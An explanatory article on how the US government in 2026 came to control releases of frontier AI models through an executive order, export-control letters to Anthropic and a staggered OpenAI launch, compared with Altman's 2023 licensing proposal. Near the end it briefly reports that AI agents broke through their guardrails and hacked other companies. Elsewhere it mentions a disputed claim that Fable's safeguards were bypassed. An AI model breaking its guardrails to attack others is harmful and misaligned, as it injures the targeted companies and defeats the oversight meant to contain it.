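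Altman had already raised OpenAI's reasons for opposing approval at the 2023 hearing, when he told Welch that an agency might slow American companies and let China get ahead. At the time, he treated this as a risk that a good agency could manage, but by 2025 it was his main argument. He may have changed his mind. He may also have been responding to the political climate, as Marcus's view that he reads the room would suggest, since Trump, on his first day back in office, had revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Commercial interest could also explain the shift, because by 2025 OpenAI was releasing models so often that it would have been one of the agency's most frequent applicants.

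Altman's position on testing changed less, since OpenAI still wants Congress to require common tests and independent assessments of the leading laboratories. It is therefore fair to say that he reversed his position on requiring approval before release, but not that OpenAI gave up on federal rules altogether.

Altman has moved back towards caution on the speed of development. In September 2026 he backed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He and his co-founders had already suggested in the superintelligence post that the leading developers could agree to limit how much AI capability grew each year. Supporting a slowdown does not commit him to licensing, because companies could agree on a pace without giving any official the power to refuse a particular model.

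### A voluntary order

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos with exceptional hacking abilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), as the order is titled, told agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack and defend computers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that specialises in communications and codes, would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

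Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners, such as companies running critical infrastructure. They could also work with the government to select those partners. Nothing in that section of the order, it stated, authorised a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models.

The order addressed a much narrower range of dangers than Altman's proposal. Only hacking ability could make a model "covered", and it was not one of the three capabilities he had named to the senators. A model that could help someone design a virus would not qualify unless it was also good at breaking into computers. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the order stopped short of formal licensing. It warned that the order could leave gaps if major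 developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks.

### The letter to Anthropic

But ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department wrote to Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign persons living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

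Export control law covers technology as well as goods. Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. The department can also impose a license requirement on a single company by letter, without publishing a rule, as it had previously done to block sales of advanced chips to China. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) wrote that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. He found the legal basis plausible, at least on its face.

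The letter's weak point is that answering a foreigner's question may not count as an export, because the user sees a reply but never receives the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Mayer Brown cited three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. The House had already passed a bill in January 2026 to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked that power. Also, one of the two provisions the department relied on concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners from every country.

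Rozenshtein suggested a way round this problem. The rules define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a reply containing attack code might itself count as an export. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter targeted the models themselves, not particular replies. Commerce could also argue that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on many of its answers. The essay compares this to reconstructing a program's source code from its runnable version. Engineers can sometimes do that, with difficulty, but the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the runnable version as this kind of export.

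The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner had shown how to get past Fable's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique it had reviewed found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It said US and British government testers had helped attack the safeguards before launch, and that no tester had found a method that worked broadly. A published standard would have defined how serious a flaw had to be to justify withdrawing a model, though it would not have settled how dangerous the technique was.

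On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners from the license requirement for Mythos. On 30 June it told Anthropic that a license was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) criticized the settlement, made in private letters, for giving other companies no standard for what had caused or ended the shutdown. It also warned that companies might disclose fewer vulnerabilities if the government responded to disclosures with recalls.

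### OpenAI's customers

While Anthropic's models were still under restriction, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and opened the model to a small group of partners on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI shared customers' names and the government gave feedback.

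OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those defending computers against attack. A license like the one Altman proposed in 2023 would also have kept tools from these people while an application was pending. But OpenAI said it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases", so it was partly objecting to improvised decisions.

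The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch by 8 July, less than two weeks after the preview began. OpenAI had agreed to the delay two weeks after the government forced a competitor to take its best models offline. OpenAI was legally free to refuse the government's request, but the competitor's shutdown gave it a strong reason to comply.

### A license without a licensing law

In *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) called the result of these events a "de facto" licensing system. Adam Conner works for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, and had made the case in August in its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argued that no single step amounted to licensing, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model had to meet, who could use it early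 and when the public could have it. The threat of export controls made the voluntary part hard to refuse.

Some people politically closer to the administration reached the same conclusion. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, described an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, says its author predicted when Trump signed the order that it would lead to involuntary preapproval.

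The export controls were consistent with the wording of the order's promise not to create a license, although Conner thought they starkly contradicted that promise. The promise limits only what that section of the order authorises, and Commerce used powers it claimed under a 2018 statute. The promise therefore offers developers little reassurance, because the government can keep it and still make a license compulsory under other powers.

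The term "licensing system" also overstates the government's control. No law required OpenAI to get approval for GPT-5.6. The framework for testing models that the administration finalised in August explicitly does not restrict open models after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). A source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers did not care about. Conner's description therefore fits the leading American laboratories much better than the rest of the industry.

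The 2026 system included the power to stop a model, which Altman had asked for, but few of the safeguards he had proposed with it.

| | Altman's proposal in 2023 | Government practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A new agency, which Congress would have to create | An executive order and existing export control law |
| Standards | Safety standards that many outside groups help to update | Classified tests and an unpublished framework |
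| Independent audits | By experts outside the company and the agency | None required |
| Appeal | Not described | None in the order, and limited court review of export controls |

A statute would have forced Congress to decide which models the agency could stop and on what grounds. In 2026, a few officials made those decisions one company at a time. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic order and did not need to. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* described this reliance on executive discretion as typical of how the administration governed.

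The White House told Axios in August that it did not plan to publish the framework, which was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the records and received 132 pages that month. Marcus (2026) described them in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, subtitled "Very partly". Around the start of November, the administration declined to hand over key documents despite an agreement to do so, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

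The good reasons for keeping the test questions secret do not apply to the threshold for a covered model or the procedure for clearing one. Mayer Brown noted that Commerce could use an existing category of export controls to publish technical criteria for the models that concerned it.

Independent experts had no formal role in the order. The NSA would decide which models were covered, after consulting other officials. In November, the Associated Press reported that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026).

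People can normally challenge a federal agency's decisions in court under a general statute, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from that statute in 2018. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. The department dropped the requirement a week later. The executive order does not give anyone a right to sue over how the government applies it.

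Without published criteria or an easy way to appeal, it is hard to tell a security decision from a political one. The Defense Department was already fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export letter. Conner imagined a president giving one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the other, but he gave no evidence that anything like this had happened. The request to OpenAI is some evidence against simple favouritism, since it restricted a company not in a similar fight with the administration.

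Most of the critics thought the government should have some power over dangerous models. Conner accepted that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate, and wanted Congress to allow temporary restrictions subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. Amodei had called for such a power days before the letter arrived, provided it included protection against political favouritism. By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was therefore closer than OpenAI to the position Altman had taken at the Senate hearing.

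### Rules without licenses

California, New York and Illinois have chosen disclosure, incident reports or audits for frontier models instead of licenses, so developers there can release a model without official approval.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act after AI agents broke through their guardrails and hacked other companies in 2026. According to an opinion article in CyberScoop, the bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order leading laboratories to install ways to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. The article expressed doubt that such switches would solve the problem. The agency's power would resemble Altman's idea of withdrawing a license, but the bill would not require developers to have one.
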